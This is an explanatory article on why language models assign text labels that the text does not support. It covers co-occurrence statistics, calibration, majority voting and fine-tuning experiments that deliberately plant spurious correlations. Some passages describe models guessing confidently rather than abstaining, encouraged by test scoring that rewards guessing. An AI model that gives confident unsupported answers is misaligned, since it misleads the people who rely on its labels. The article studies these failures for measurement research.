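# Bias inherited from training data when language models classify text

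## What an unsupported label is

An unsupported label is a category that a language model assigns to a text although nothing in the text states or implies it. Classifying text means sorting pieces of writing into categories, such as complaints by subject, speeches by political position, or online comments by whether they break a rule. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work because anyone who can describe a category in plain words can have a model apply it to thousands of texts. One likely reason a model assigns an unsupported label is that words in the text often appeared with that category in the model's training data.

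Quite a few people depend on such labels. Social scientists use them to turn speeches and interviews into numbers, and the low price is a strong incentive. *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 can rate 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes for $3.46, compared with about $2,600 for human coders. Researchers and firms use them to find out what customers complain about. *LLM-Powered Analysis of IoT User Reviews* (Protick, Peddinti and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify about 91,000 Amazon reviews of fitness trackers, smart speakers and security cameras, and found security or privacy concerns in about 5% of them. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) adds that such labels are also used to moderate content and to train other models.

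### From the next word to a category

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare the result with logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few weighted predictors. In a regression the analyst usually picks the predictors. A language model computes thousands of its own from the input and converts them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

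$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_V}}, \qquad s_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that token *i* comes next, and *s*ᵢ is that token's score. To get the score, the model multiplies two equally long lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The lists are **h**, the numbers the model has computed from the input, and **w**ᵢ, the learned weights for token *i*. The better the two lists match, the more probable the token. Dividing by the sum over all *V* tokens in the vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one.

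The categories come from the prompt, the written input that describes the task, and not from this formula. If the prompt ends with an instruction to classify a student's goal as specific or vague, "specific" and "vague" become likely continuations, and whichever one the model writes is the label. Fang and colleagues warn that this is "the most likely continuation, not necessarily the true or correct label". Anything in the pretraining corpus that makes a category name more likely after certain words can push the answer towards that name, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Developers usually train models further to follow instructions, which shifts the probabilities again.

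The core of a serious classification prompt is the codebook, the written definitions and rules that determine when each category applies. Fang and colleagues give the example of a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal that names the Friday morning tutorial and includes reading "all the materials" scores 1, and one that specifies the five assigned articles scores 2. The analyst can also add a few labelled examples to the prompt and restrict the answer to a fixed format, here a whole number from 0 to 2, so that it can go straight into a spreadsheet.

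Protick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on labelled reviews of the same kind, then asked it whether each review "explicitly mentions any security or privacy concerns". The model had to answer yes or no, explain its answer briefly and, if the answer was yes, name the themes. Each prompt also included two examples from a labelled collection, the review most similar to the one being classified and the most similar one with the opposite label.

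A model abstains when it chooses an option such as "none" or "cannot determine". If the list of categories has no such option, the model has to name a category even for a text that supports none of them.

### The older meaning of "generative classifier"

A language model that writes a category name in answer to a prompt is a generative classifier in the current, loose sense, because it generates the label as text. In the older statistical sense, a generative classifier models how texts of each class are likely to look. To classify a text *x*, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying, for each class *y*, the probability of *x* given *y* by how common *y* is. It then picks the class with the largest product, *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*). Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 is an early example, and the naive Bayes method is a later one. A discriminative classifier instead directly estimates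 *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the class given the text.

A prompted language model is discriminative under that division, even though it is called generative, because the text comes first and the model estimates the probability of the label that follows.

A reader could easily misapply the result of *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), which trained both statistical kinds of classifier, generative and discriminative, from scratch. It compared them on five collections of data in which a misleading feature usually goes along with the right answer. In one collection of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men, so a model can do well by looking for signs of a man. On all five collections, the generative classifiers in the older sense did better on examples where the misleading feature pointed to the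 wrong answer. The margin was modest on the only text collection, a set of online comments. In the group of comments with the lowest accuracy, the generative classifier was correct 61.4% of the time, against 53.3% for the standard discriminative model, but its accuracy on ordinary test comments was lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%.

Li and colleagues classified each comment by running it through their text model once per class, with a marker for the class at the front, and choosing the class that made the whole comment most probable. Asking a chatbot for a label doesn't involve this comparison, so the encouraging claim in the paper's title may not hold for prompted models.

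### The smart lock

Suppose a guest writes of a rented flat, "The smart lock made the flat feel really secure." The rental firm uses a model to sort its reviews into security, cleanliness, noise, location and "none", and a review can belong to more than one category. Under the codebook, noise applies whenever the guest mentions being disturbed by sound. The model answers "security, noise". The security label is correct, but the noise label is unsupported because the guest doesn't mention sound.

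This case is an invented illustration with no known published source, so it is not evidence that a model has ever made this mistake, let alone that models make it often. It is useful because the text is short enough for a reader to see at a glance that the label has no basis.

Some web pages discuss smart locks and noise together. Vacasa's *Smart home essentials for your vacation rental*, a rental manager's page for home owners, covers smart locks and then noise monitoring devices. Airbnb's *Restrictions on security cameras and other devices in homes* covers security cameras, noise decibel monitors and smart home devices. Locks and noise appear together because people who manage rentals buy both kinds of device, not because locks are loud. A model that learned this link and applied it to guest reviews would be using a spurious association, which is a statistical link between a feature of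 a text and a category that does not hold for the task at hand. Whether the link could change a label depends on its weight relative to the evidence in the review. These pages show that such text exists, but they are not evidence that any model learned the link.

### Support and truth

One can ask two things about any label: whether the text supports it, and whether it is true of the world. Wang and Song call the first property evidential validity. A label has it when the text it describes supports it. They drew up a table that crosses the two questions for a study of celebrity names, where a model might supply a famous actor's profession for a text that never mentions one. The same table works for the label "noise" and a rented flat:

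| | The flat is noisy | The flat is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **The review supports "noise"** | The guest writes that the lock beeped all night, and it did. The label is valid and true. | The guest writes that the lock beeped all night, but posts the review under the wrong flat. The label is valid, though untrue of this flat. |
| **The review does not support "noise"** | The guest only praises the lock's security. The flat happens to stand above a loud bar. The label is invalid, though true. | The guest only praises the lock's security, and the flat is quiet. The label is invalid and untrue. |

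In the top right cell, the model applied the codebook correctly. The codebook defines noise by what the guest mentions, and the guest mentioned beeping. Correcting the wrong address is not part of the model's task.

The bottom-left cell is the troublesome one. If the firm checks its labels against a log of neighbours' complaints, the log will confirm that the flat is noisy and the label will pass. Wang and Song point out that any check against outside records will necessarily approve labels of this sort. Checks by human coders can also fail, since a coder who knows the flat may make the same unsupported inference as the model. A random sample of labels will seldom include the sparse texts in which the problem arises.

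An unsupported label can do harm even when it is true, because the variable no longer measures what the firm thinks it measures. The firm wanted to count guests who mentioned noise, but its count now also includes guests who mentioned a lock but not noise. If the firm then tests whether flats with smart locks draw more complaints about noise, the labels will bias the answer towards yes, regardless of what the guests wrote about noise.

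Some unsupported labels, called memory shortcuts, come from facts the model has stored about a particular person or thing. It would be a memory shortcut if the guest had named a hotel notorious for its nightclub and the model had added "noise" because of what it had learned about that hotel. The plain smart lock is different because it has no name for the model to recall, so the label comes only from a general pattern of words appearing together.

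A text can fail to support a label in two ways, which Wang and Song test separately. The guest may contradict the label ("we didn't hear a sound all night"), in which case a valid label has to match what the guest said. Or the guest may not mention the subject, in which case the model should omit the category, or explicitly abstain if it must give an answer. A model that handles contradictions well may still assign labels for things the guest didn't mention.

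Asirvatham and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction. They want a measurement to be accurate, meaning that it agrees with human labels or outside facts, and also direct, meaning that the relevant content of the text drives it. The failure of directness that matters most here is what they call shortcut inference, as when a model rates a speech as pro-environment because of the speaker's party. Unlike evidential validity, directness concerns how a label came about. A model might assign "noise" to "the smart lock beeped all night" because of the word "lock" rather than the beeping. The label would still be valid, and the fault would show only when another guest mentioned a silent lock. Exposing the fault takes a minimal pair, which is two texts that differ in only one detail.

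Across more than 1,000 labelling tasks, Asirvatham and colleagues found GPT generally indistinguishable from human evaluators. Their evidence also indicates that it does not infer one attribute from another. The first author works at OpenAI, which makes the model, but the breadth of the comparison is still some evidence that model labels are not mostly guesswork. These findings describe typical performance, which can be good even when particular words mislead the model.

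### Errors that look the same

Some stray "noise" labels come from random error rather than an association. Fang and colleagues note that a model's output can vary slightly from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero, because of things like server scheduling. The firm can't tell from a single label which explanation is right. If it submits the smart-lock review ten times and "noise" appears once, random error is a reasonable guess. If "noise" appears all ten times, and also for other reviews that praise a smart lock but never for reviews that praise a doorman, then something about locks is probably causing it.

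Other disputes arise because the category is ambiguous. Suppose a guest writes "wonderfully quiet, and the smart lock felt safe". The review belongs under "noise" if that category is a topic, but not if it is a type of complaint, because the guest is praising the quiet. If a model picks the wrong reading, the firm is at fault for not writing down what it meant; the model has not invented anything. Halterman and Keith, in *What is a protest anyway?*, worry that language models make it easier to leave a category undefined. Human coders given only the word "protest" would ask what counts as one, whereas a model can "silently accept" the undefined term and return labels anyway.

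People also disagree about labels, and how much depends on the task. Fang and colleagues expect human coders to inevitably differ over hate speech, but on the study-goal codebook four expert annotators reached an agreement score above 0.85. When careful coders disagree about a text, "unsupported" is too strong a word for a model's label that matches some of theirs. Coders would probably agree about the review that only praises the lock's security.

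A text can also support a label by reasonable implication. "The lock beeped all night" supports "noise" without using the word, and so does "we were grateful for the earplugs". Whoever writes the instructions decides how much implication to allow. Wang and Song told their models to use what the text "explicitly stated or clearly implied". Protick and colleagues asked only for what a review "explicitly mentions", and a strict coder might reject the earplugs comment under that wording. "The flat is above a bar" is harder. Many readers would expect noise there, but the guest reports none and may have slept well. A workable test is whether a coder can point to words that would make it hard for someone who knows nothing else about the flat to deny that noise disturbed the guest. The beeping passes easily, the bar probably fails, and praise for the lock's security clearly fails.

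### Precision and recall

Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with reference labels, which usually come from human coders working from the same codebook. The two main measures are precision, the share of the model's assigned labels that are right, and recall, the share of the true cases that the model finds.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews mention noise, and the model assigns "noise" to 60 reviews, 45 of them correctly. Precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Any unsupported labels are among the 15 wrong ones, so they lower precision but don't affect recall. They have little effect on accuracy, which is still 98% (980 of 1,000 reviews) even though the label is wrong a quarter of the time it appears.

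This affects rare categories most. Protick and colleagues report precision and recall above 97% on a validation set labelled by human annotators. On unfiltered reviews, precision was 88.7% and recall was 93.4%, averaged with equal weight for each class. Half the reviews in their labelled collection raised a concern, compared with only about one in twenty unfiltered reviews, and that difference alone can lower precision a lot. A model that catches 97% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest has a precision of 97% when half the texts are true cases, but only 63% when 5% are.

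Errors in the reference labels also distort both numbers. If the human coders, like the model, associate smart locks with noise monitors and tick "noise" for the same review, the model's unsupported label counts as correct and its precision goes up.

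## How word associations become labels

A language model learns to predict words partly from which words occur together. For example, "door" and "code" are more likely than "trombone" to come later in a text about a smart lock. According to the theory in this section, these associations also influence the model's answer when someone asks it for a label. Most steps in the theory are simple arithmetic, but it is uncertain how much weight the model still gives an association once its prompt contains the whole review and a codebook.

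### Scoring a category name

Early users of language models classified texts by computing how probable each category name was as a continuation of the prompt. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe the standard method, which chooses the name *y* with the highest probability *P*(*y* | *x*) given the prompt *x*. If a name has several tokens, the method multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. A chatbot that writes out a label makes a similar choice, but from all possible continuations rather than only the category names.

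In the formula for next-token probabilities given earlier, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{\,s_i - s_j}$$

Adding a fixed amount to the gap between two labels' scores multiplies the odds between them by a fixed factor. If the words "smart lock" raise the score of the label "noise" relative to the other labels, they raise its odds, regardless of why the words and the label are linked.

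### Co-occurrence and mutual information

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, such as a sentence or a page. Raw counts are a poor guide to association because common words co-occur with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing how often *x* and *y* appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

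Pointwise mutual information is zero when two items occur independently and positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance. With base-2 logarithms, each extra unit means that the ratio of their actual rate of co-occurrence to the rate expected by chance doubles.

In an invented corpus of 10,000 texts about rented flats, 500 discuss noise. The phrase "smart lock" appears in 50 of those 500 and in 38 of the other 9,500. If the phrase and the topic were unrelated, we would expect 4.4 of the 88 texts containing the phrase to discuss noise. The actual number is 50, about 11 times as many, so the mutual information is about 3.5.

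A language model keeps no such table. It adjusts its internal numbers to predict text, and associations like this one help it to predict.

### The smart lock in numbers

Bayes' rule turns the association into a probability. In its odds form, the odds of a label given some evidence are the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing the evidence, times a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{noise} \mid \text{lock})}{P(\text{no noise} \mid \text{lock})} = \frac{P(\text{noise})}{P(\text{no noise})} \times \frac{P(\text{lock} \mid \text{noise})}{P(\text{lock} \mid \text{no noise})}$$

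All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 5% of the firm's reviews concern noise, so the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In the corpus above, "smart lock" appears in 10% of the texts that discuss noise and 0.4% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25. Multiplying the prior odds by 25 gives odds of 25 to 19, so a review containing "smart lock" has about a 57% probability of concerning noise. A model that worked this way and picked the more likely answer would label such a review "noise" even if it never mentioned sound.

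This calculation uses only one piece of evidence. The review also contains no words about sound, which a good reader would count heavily against the label. Suppose the absence of such words is 100 times less common in reviews about noise than in other reviews. Multiplying the odds by 1/100 lowers the probability to 1.3%. So the association can produce the label only if the model gives too little weight to the absence of these words.

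Learning to predict text could plausibly lead a model to assign a label for a subject that the text doesn't mention. When a model predicts the next words of a web page, the absence of a subject so far is weak evidence about whether it will come up next. On Vacasa's page for home owners, the passage about smart locks doesn't mention sound, yet the next heading is "Noise monitoring devices", so predicting "noise" there would have been correct. In classification, the label should depend on what the guest has written, not on what might follow. Training to follow instructions should teach a model the difference. Under this theory, unsupported labels should appear where that training has fallen short.

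### Hosts' pages and guests' reviews

Companies market smart locks and noise monitors together to people who rent out homes. Vacasa gives owners who sign up both devices at no extra cost, and its "Security" section offers relief from worry about "lost keys, noisy guests". Operto's *Mews and Noiseaware Integration* advertises notifications from "smart locks and noise monitoring devices" when guests get too loud. Operto mainly sells access control, and Hospitality Technology's *Operto and NoiseAware Partner to Provide Connected Smart Noise Solution for Hotels* covers its partnership with a noise-monitoring firm, aimed at hotels and short-term rentals.

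The effect of this marketing on any model is still conjecture. Publicity from three companies does not show how common such text is in a pretraining corpus, and the true likelihood ratio could be far below 25.

Even a ratio that holds in the corpus may not hold in the reviews, because it depends on who is writing and why. Guests write about their stay, not about which devices to buy. If guests who complain of noise mention smart locks no more often than other guests do, the ratio among reviews is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. Holtzman and colleagues make a related point about reporting bias, the gap between what is true and what people bother to write down. Language models learn what people are likely to write, mostly on websites whose text is easy to collect.

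A ratio that was right for the reviews wouldn't make the label valid either, since the firm wants to know what this guest mentioned.

### Prompts that demand a category

Some prompts require the model to choose at least one category and offer no "none" option. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for the review "We stayed two nights in May" a model would give "none" a probability of 90%, "location" 4%, "noise" 3%, "cleanliness" 2% and "security" 1%. Without "none", the other four probabilities scale up to total 100%, and "location" rises from 4% to 40%. It becomes the label because it is the most likely of the four, even though none of them fits the review. When the words of a text don't clearly favour any category, a faint association can decide the label.

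Giving a model the option to answer "NA" helps only if the model uses it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified invented species names and were explicitly allowed to answer "NA". Of the 11,399 answers, 33.6% still gave a category. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The test can't show what caused the guesses, which might have come from the sound of the Latin names or from a habit of answering.

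### Scoring that punishes abstention

That habit may come from the way developers test their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

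The remedy is to make errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero, an answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of

$$p - L(1 - p),$$

which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At 57%, the "noise" label clears the first threshold and fails the other two. A model that followed the rule would assign the label under a penalty of 1 and abstain under a penalty of 3.

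Kalai and colleagues also showed that instructions can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. Of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini by default declined to answer 63.2%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earn credit, and so invited a best guess, the model declined 1.5%, while correct answers rose to 21.8% and errors to 76.7%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

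The argument applies only partly to text classification. "None" is often the right label for a review, whereas answering "I don't know" to a factual question is an admission of failure. A test that includes reviews with no applicable category will reward a model for choosing "none". The pressure to guess comes from tests in which every text belongs to some category.

Penalties also have a limited effect when associations are strong, because a penalty makes a model act on its uncertainty and a strong association can leave it with too little. If "smart lock" were 250 times more likely to appear in texts about noise, the same arithmetic would give a probability of 93%, which is above even the 90% threshold.

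### Names that are common words

The prior odds in the calculation were the share of reviews that concern noise. A model's own starting point can differ from that share because some category names are common words, which are more likely to follow almost any text. Holtzman and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 chose correctly between "USA" and "Canada", but when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it gave "Canada" the higher probability because "Canada" is a much more common string. Similarly, a model might apply a label less often if a firm called the category "acoustic nuisance" instead of "noise", even with an identical definition.

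Researchers attacked this problem in 2021. Holtzman and colleagues divided each name's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short stub that left out the text to be classified:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{stub}})}$$

This is the ratio used in pointwise mutual information, with the stub providing the baseline for the task. They compared it with contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues had introduced the same year. That method gives the model inputs without content, such as "N/A", and adjusts the probabilities until all the labels are equally likely for those inputs. On a standard test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the largest GPT-3 scored 63.6% with raw probabilities, 71.4% with the ratio and 75.8% with contextual calibration. On a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the smallest GPT-3 scored higher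 without the question and passage (62.2%) than with them (58.5%).

Those models are long obsolete and were not trained to follow instructions, but work on the problem has continued. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also favour some labels because of their length, and extended calibration to label names of several tokens by first adjusting each probability for length. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses contextual calibration as a baseline, for models that generate text by filling in gaps instead of writing from left to right. It also tests batch calibration, which subtracts the average score gap across a group of texts, but uses it to locate the bias and not as a fix to deploy. One drawback of batch calibration is that a review's label could depend on which other reviews are in its batch.

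None of these methods would help with the smart lock, because they correct the prior and leave the likelihood ratio unchanged. Calibration removes the bias toward a category's name that appears when the input is empty, but the smart lock has its effect only when it is in the text. These methods could even do harm. If the model starts with a 5% probability for "noise", the ratio of 25 raises it to 57%. If calibration first raises the starting probability to 50%, the same ratio raises it to 96%.

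### Asking again

A common way to make model labels more reliable is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. This works well against random error. If a model adds a stray "noise" label independently on 10% of runs, the chance that at least six of eleven runs contain it is about 0.03%.

The same procedure makes a wrong answer more likely for the smart lock. If each run has a 57% chance of giving "noise", the majority answer will be "noise" 68% of the time with eleven runs and about 92% of the time with 101. Voting finds the model's most common answer, which is wrong here. With the randomness setting at zero, the firm would probably get "noise" on nearly every run and might mistake the agreement for confidence.

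Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove the general result for repeated samples from one model. As the number of votes grows, the chance of failure on a given item tends to zero if the right answer is the model's most common one, and to certainty if it isn't. They then tested 13 fairly small open models with up to 30 samples each. On grade-school mathematics, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4% of the time, but voting over direct answers captured almost none of that potential. For numerical estimates the error has two parts:

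$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{N}$$

Only the second part shrinks as the number of samples, *N*, increases. In their estimation task, bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the total by only about 6%.

Voting became known for its results on a different kind of problem. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses a well-known gain of 17.9 percentage points on the same type of mathematics questions, and attributes it to errors that differ between samples. A model that reasons toward an answer can make mistakes at many points, so its wrong answers differ from one another while its right ones agree. When a model picks a label from a short list, there are far fewer ways for its errors to differ.

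In *From Stochasticity to Signal*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) simulated ratings of whether callers to a business were dissatisfied. When errors were independent given the caller's true state, the majority of five ratings had a correlation of 0.915 with the truth. When some calls were harder than others, so that errors were concentrated on the same calls, the correlation was 0.659 even with ten ratings. Both simulations kept the error rate on every call below 50%. They therefore don't cover a review with a 57% chance of the wrong label, for which extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

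Checks that look for disagreement can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that measures of uncertainty "fail completely" when a model keeps giving the same wrong output with high certainty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise notes that consistent, systematic errors can escape methods based on agreement.

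The firm could instead poll different models, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes when *N* voters are each right with probability *p* and the correlation between any two is ρ:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

As *N* grows, the variance of the average vote approaches *p*(1 − *p*)ρ instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging thirty votes reduces the variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones.

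Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against one third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On exam questions like these, a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could also produce agreement, so the figures don't show that a shared word association caused it.

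### What the theory predicts

If associations cause unsupported labels, the errors should be most common where the text doesn't mention the label's subject. A guest who writes "the lock beeped all night" or "we didn't hear a sound" gives enough evidence about noise to outweigh a ratio of 25, but there is little to counter the association when a guest doesn't mention noise at all. Because hard texts of all kinds cause errors, the prediction must be more specific. The model should add categories more often than it misses them, and the added categories should be ones commonly associated with words in the text. The earlier comparison with reviews that praise a doorman is one way to check this.

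The errors should also depend on the category's name. If the firm keeps the definition of "noise" but renames the category "acoustic nuisance" or gives it an anonymous code, the number of unsupported labels should change. A model that used only the definition would give the same labels after the change. The test is imperfect because the definition has its own associations. It includes the word "sound", which also appears on pages about noise monitors.

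The same errors should recur across models, because developers train them on much of the same public text. A model whose pretraining corpus contained few pages for hosts should make this mistake less often. Recurrence alone is weak evidence that the training data is the cause, because an ambiguous codebook would also lead different models to the same wrong label. Researchers can separate the two causes by planting a correlation in the training data and checking whether the labels follow it.

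## Training experiments with a planted correlation

Researchers can test whether an association causes wrong labels by creating the association themselves. They pick a feature that is irrelevant to the task, arrange the training examples so that it correlates with one label, and train a model on them. Then they test the model on examples where the feature points to the wrong label. If a model trained without the association makes far fewer errors on the same test, the association caused the difference. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

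### Restaurant reviews and ambiance

The experiment closest to the smart lock example uses restaurant reviews. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started from CEBaB, a public collection of short reviews with notes on whether each one mentions things like food, service, noise or ambiance. They kept only the positive reviews that mention ambiance and the negative reviews that don't, so that a mention of ambiance always went with a good score. This left 4,038 training examples, of which they used 2,019 to plant the correlation. They then tested on 4,279 counter-examples, where the correlation was reversed. Seven open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each had to rate a review's sentiment from 0 to 4.

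On average, 40.3% of the answers to the counter-examples followed the false link. This figure covers only runs where the planting worked, because Africa and Mani left out the others. It probably also includes some ordinary errors, since it is easy to misjudge whether a lukewarm review is positive or negative.

In one respect, restaurant reviews are a harder test than the smart lock, because a review expresses an opinion that can counter the planted association. The association still determined the label in many cases. The theory predicted errors mainly where the text doesn't mention the subject, but a strong enough association evidently causes them even where the text contradicts the label.

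The link in this experiment had no exceptions, which is rare in natural text. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) describes an experiment with a weaker link, using 1,755 reviews from the same collection. The correlation between mentioning food and the outcome was 0.72, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. A standard classifier was right 85% of the time with the original data and 64% of the time with the planted link, so a link with many exceptions can still greatly reduce accuracy.

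The filtering method comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models for Text Classification*. They wanted to know whether models associate labels with whole concepts and not only with particular words. In their example, a model trained on reviews of burgers and salsa learns to associate food with a positive label. It then gives a positive label to a complaint about a "Thai steak", a phrase that never appeared in the training reviews. If models associate labels with locks in the same way, deleting "smart lock" from the firm's reviews would not help much, because "keypad" and "door code" express the same concept.

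Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by comparing accuracy on texts that do and don't mention a concept *c*. For texts whose true label is *i*, the difference is

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{accuracy}(i, \text{with } c) - \mathrm{accuracy}(i, \text{without } c)$$

and with two labels the bias is

$$\mathrm{Bias}(c) = \Delta_{\text{positive}} - \Delta_{\text{negative}}.$$

Suppose that mentioning music raises a model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative ones from 90% to 80%. The bias is 5 − (−10) = 15 points. A model unaffected by mentions of music would score zero. For ratings with more than two levels, Zhou and colleagues averaged such differences over pairs of ratings.

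In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on Amazon shoe reviews. When they filtered the data so that every review mentioning colour was positive, the bias for colour rose from 1.4 to 15.0 points. Accuracy on reviews that mention colour fell from 55.5% to 48.2%, while accuracy on the others hardly changed, going from 57.2% to 57.6%. An overall accuracy score would hide much of this drop if few reviews mentioned colour. But filtering reduced the bias for music in film reviews from 12.1 to 8.3 points.

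### Warnings and self-agreement

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling a model to ignore a false link it had learned would help. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the ambiance reviews. Their prompts also listed the topics of each review, which made the link easier to learn. After training, they added a sentence to the test prompt saying that reviews can have any score from 0 to 4 "regardless of category", but this made only a small difference.

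Wichers and colleagues got much better results by stating the false link in the training prompts, with sentences such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", and leaving the sentence out at test time. The best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted link, averaged over at least ten training runs. A sentence making the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse, so the prompt had to describe the actual link.

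They explain this with a rough model of what training changes. Let *T*\* be how strongly the training answers follow the link, and *T*ₛ how strongly the untrained model follows it when the prompt states it. After training with that prompt, the model's reliance on the link under an ordinary prompt changes by

$$k\,(T^{*} - T_s),$$

where *k* is the share of what the model learned that carries over to ordinary prompts. If stating the link already makes the model follow it as strongly as the training answers do, then *T*ₛ equals *T*\* and the model has nothing left to learn. The results fit this reasonably well. Across the prompts they tried on these reviews, the correlation between how strongly a prompt induced the error before training and how well it protected the model was 0.90.

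A rental firm that uses a finished model can't apply this remedy, because it doesn't control the training and may not know what links the model has learned. Its codebook, like the weak warning, affects the model only during use. But the warning was a single general sentence, given to a small model that had just learned the opposite from its examples. A precise definition of "noise" given to a much larger model could well work better.

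Africa and Mani studied another possible remedy, training a model to agree with itself, which resembles asking a model several times and taking the majority answer. One of their seven methods samples three answers, picks the one the model finds most probable and trains the model on it. Across all methods, the training reduced reliance on the ambiance link in 86 of 173 runs, about half. When a model consistently follows a false link, its own answers contain little that would correct it. Two 70-billion-parameter models did better, with reductions in nine of ten runs and an average drop of 25.5 percentage points, but the researchers trained each of these with only one random starting point.

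### Surnames and confident errors

The ambiance experiments don't show whether the models were confident in their wrong answers, which matters because many checks on model labels look for low confidence. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested such checks with invented people, which let them control all the information the models had about those people.

Wang and colleagues made up 20,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. They gave every surname a typical value for each attribute, much as surnames ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. A person got the value typical of their surname with probability ρ and a random one otherwise, so ρ set the strength of the link. The researchers then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10,000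 of these people, describing each person in 50 different ways. They also trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same kind of facts.

They asked the models about people who were not in the training data and tried five ways of detecting invented answers. Three measured how improbable or uncertain the model's words were, and a fourth used the model's attention scores, which record how much weight it gives to each part of the input. The fifth was a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of falsehood in the model's internal numbers. Several methods worked well when ρ was zero, but all got worse as ρ increased, and most were of little use at high values such as 0.9.

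Training the models to decline to answer didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues added examples in which the right answer to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". When the links were stronger, the models declined less often when asked about 5,000 other unknown people, and they also recalled less about the people they had been trained on. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problems as those with 100 million.

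The arithmetic helps explain why signs of doubt disappear. If ρ is 0.9 and new people follow the same rule, guessing from the surname is right about 90% of the time. A model that makes this guess with 90% confidence is well calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but that confidence doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about the person. In the smart lock example, confidence in the "noise" label could likewise come from the association alone.

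Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified mathematical model, that any method that generalises from its examples also picks up the false link, and so becomes confident about cases it has never seen. A method that only memorises its examples makes invented answers easy to detect, but it is useless as a classifier because it can't generalise.

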